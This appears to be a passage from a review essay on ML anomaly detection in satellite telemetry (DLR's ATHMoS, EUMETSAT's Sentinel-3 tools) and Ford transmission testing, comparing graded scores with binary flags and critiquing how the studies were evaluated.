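ATHMoS, the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System, has been in use at the German Space Operations Center since 2022. It checks more than 1,000 parameters from two radar satellites. The system divides each parameter's record into 90-minute windows, each about one orbit long, with a new window starting every 30 minutes (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, 2025).

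Each window receives two scores, one from a model trained on the past year and updated weekly, and one from a model trained on the past month and updated daily. Together, the scores help to separate lasting anomalies from short-term deviations. A window above the threshold gets high priority only if neighbouring windows also deviate. Short events can still get high priority, because every moment falls in three overlapping windows.

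The weekly update leaves out earlier high-priority detections so that the model does not learn them as normal. This works less well against slow deterioration, because a change too gradual to get high priority can enter the training data.

Helmsauer and colleagues injected artificial anomalies and found that ATHMoS flagged far too long a period around each one. Its smoothing step used the Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of waves, and this spread local disturbances over time. The error could also distort the priorities, since a short disturbance spread over many windows looks like a sustained one. They switched to a filter that smooths using only nearby values, which narrowed the detections and nearly eliminated false alarms at the edges of the analysed period.

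Discrete parameters, such as status indicators, caused more false alarms than continuous ones, such as temperatures. Many discrete parameters change state on a schedule unrelated to the satellite's orbit, so an ordinary change can look new in a 90-minute window. Helmsauer and colleagues planned to use 24-hour windows for these parameters. They also treated counters separately, because smoothing had caused false alarms there too.

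Engineers can mark an ATHMoS detection as nominal, and after someone checks the label, the system includes those data in the next training. A few such examples are often not enough to stop similar alarms. Helmsauer and colleagues say that ATHMoS found all relevant anomalies for most continuous parameters in the period they analysed, but they do not say how many there were. They now concentrate on reducing detections of behaviour that is new but irrelevant to operators.

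### EUMETSAT's coloured bands

EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, tried a nearest-neighbour detector and an autoencoder on its Sentinel-3 satellites (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM through the Application of Domain Specific Knowledge*). Both use the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each parameter over an orbit.

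The nearest-neighbour detector converts each score into a colour, using thresholds set by the users. Green means nominal, and yellow, orange and red mark increasingly large deviations. Engineers receive a weekly report, and the tool flags a parameter for them if yellow orbits reach 30% of the total, orange orbits reach 5%, or at least one orbit is red. The autoencoder's score appears as a curve beside the original measurement, with a line marking the threshold.

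The bands are a compromise between a score and a flag. They preserve some of the scores' order and assign each colour a rule for action, but they hide changes within a band. For one parameter, the autoencoder's score rose steadily for two weeks before it crossed the threshold, while the parameter itself showed no obvious change. Trollope and colleagues suggest that such a trend can reveal ageing and help engineers plan when to retrain. They therefore recommend storing the scores, and changing the detector's settings as rarely as possible because each change shifts the scores and breaks the trend.

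Engineers could not tell from a score why the detector had flagged an orbit. In one case the autoencoder flagged two orbits although the measurement looked ordinary. Scatter plots of the four statistics showed that both orbits resembled the training data, so the engineers could dismiss the flags.

The colours measure distance from the training data, although EUMETSAT calls them categories of severity. The table illustrates the difference with a temperature that had risen as the satellite aged. It gives the number of orbits in each band before and after Trollope and colleagues corrected for the expected warming.

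| Band | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 4,737 |
| Yellow | 2 | 457 |
| Orange | 1,229 | 3 |
| Red | 3,967 | 1 |

Before the correction, 76% of the orbits were red because of a predictable trend. Trollope and colleagues also tried a more detailed curve that included the seasons and the solar cycle. With 2017 as the training year, this curve reduced the number of red orbits in the first three months of 2024 from 1,290 to one, which they confirmed as a true detection. But they seem to have fitted the curve to the whole record, including those three months, so the result does not show how well the curve would forecast.

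In another case, the detector marked 43 of about 100 orbits as outliers in one week's data for a regulated voltage, enough for an alert. In a typical yellow orbit, about 4% of the readings were lower by 0.25 millivolts, the sensor's smallest step. The voltage was, if anything, steadier than in the training data. When the engineers added simulated data with this kind of variation to the training set, only four outliers remained.

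Trollope and colleagues call a detection "paranoid" when the data really are new but an expert would consider them normal. They measure paranoia as the share of all detections that are either paranoid or wrong. They don't publish overall figures for either detector, because they deliberately chose parameters with known anomalies or a lot of noise and changed the autoencoder's settings during the trial.

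One fault can also cause many detections. Each Sentinel-3 satellite carries an instrument with infrared detectors cooled to below 80 kelvin (−193 °C). When that cooling stops, temperatures change across the spacecraft and heaters respond. Gas released by the warming parts pushes the satellite slightly, which alters the speed of its reaction wheels. The detections are all correct, but together they can hide the cause. EUMETSAT therefore lets engineers name some parameters as "influencers" of others, and its tool stops evaluating the dependent parameters while an influencer is abnormal. This reduces the number of detections, but it could also hide an unrelated fault in the dependent parameters.

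In November 2020, a temperature sensor began to come loose from the outside of a Sentinel-3 satellite, but its readings did not become obviously wrong until 16 May 2022. When Trollope and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour detector on the old data, it detected the change from the start, about 18 months earlier. They doubt that earlier detection would have helped, because the readings soon returned to their usual range and satellites often warm slightly with age. Engineers would probably have dismissed the detections and added the strange readings to the training data, which would have made the detector miss later ones. This is a guess, but it fits the alarm experiments, where people ignored many alerts from a system that was often wrong.

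EUMETSAT's clearest success came from combining detections across parameters. Trollope and colleagues looked for impacts by tiny meteorites or debris, which should disturb several measurements of the satellite's orientation at once. They required outliers in at least seven of 13 parameters. The tool found all five impacts that engineers had suspected between April 2019 and June 2024, along with nine weaker candidates. Five impacts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a tool that caught only 55% of impacts would still find all five about one time in 20. The nine candidates are unconfirmed and could be small impacts or false alarms.

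### Ford's transmission tests

Ford tests every transmission at the end of the production line, which provides far more units than a satellite programme. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), Bisheh, Moradi and colleagues compute a squared Mahalanobis distance T² for each phase of the test, after compressing the sensor data to fewer features. A phase is abnormal if T² exceeds a control limit t. The overall score for a transmission is

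A = Σ w · max(0, (T² − t)/t),

where the weights w of the phases add up to 1. With a limit of 20, a T² of 30 adds half of that phase's weight, while anything below 20 adds nothing. The score therefore keeps the flag's threshold and grades only the excess, and inspectors can start with the highest-ranked transmissions.

Dividing by the limit keeps phases with high limits from dominating, but the same percentage excess still isn't equally unusual in every phase. The phases had between 16 and 42 features. If T² followed a chi-squared distribution, a 50% excess would be about 70 times rarer with 42 features than with 16.

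The score also has an upper limit, because Bisheh and colleagues estimate the normal mean and covariance from the same transmissions they are scoring. With m transmissions, T² can't exceed (m − 1)²/m. For one batch of 1,545, the limit is 1,543.0, and two transmissions came within 0.2 of it. Another, which experts considered not worth flagging, scored 1,537.6. Near the limit, T² is a poor guide to how bad a transmission is.

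The number of abnormal test steps may be more informative. In the two batches that experts reviewed, all seven transmissions with more than one abnormal step had a confirmed fault or were, in the experts' opinion, worth flagging. The same was true of only six of the 13 with one abnormal step. These numbers are small, and the pattern was identified only after the fact. The overall score increases with additional abnormal phases, but Bisheh and colleagues did not test whether higher scores correspond to more severe faults.

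They report a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.77 on the first batch, compared with 30% and 0.43 for Ford's existing model. The comparison favours the new method because it includes only the 16 transmissions that method flagged. This guarantees the new method a recall of 100% and excludes any fault that only Ford's model caught. The description of the data lists four confirmed faults in this batch of 3,174 transmissions, but only three are among the 16, so the new method apparently missed one. In a batch of another transmission type, the new method flagged 12 of 2,131, including all three confirmed faults.

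A related study, *Stagewise Anomaly Detection for E-Transaxle Quality Monitoring Using Wavelet and STFT Features* (2026), has a better design. It trains detectors on electric drive units that passed inspection and evaluates them on units whose outcomes were validated through road tests. Road tests can reveal faults that the detector missed, which expert review of flagged units alone cannot do.

### No comparison groups

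None of these reports compares operators who saw scores with operators who saw only flags. Space Station controllers receive both. At EUMETSAT, the colours came from one detector and the curves from the other, so any difference the engineers noticed could be due to the display or the detector. The people who built or adapted the systems wrote most of the reports, and the researchers who criticised IMS had their own alternatives to promote.

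According to *Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations*, engineers using one satellite monitoring system investigate days with high anomaly scores by hand and keep a history of them. Engineers could use this history to check how often high scores coincided with real faults, although it would miss faults on days with low scores.

An agency could also replay old telemetry to engineers who don't know what happened next, showing the scores to one group and only the flags to another. The loose temperature sensor would be a good test case, because the agency could see whether either group would have acted in the 18 months before the failure became obvious.
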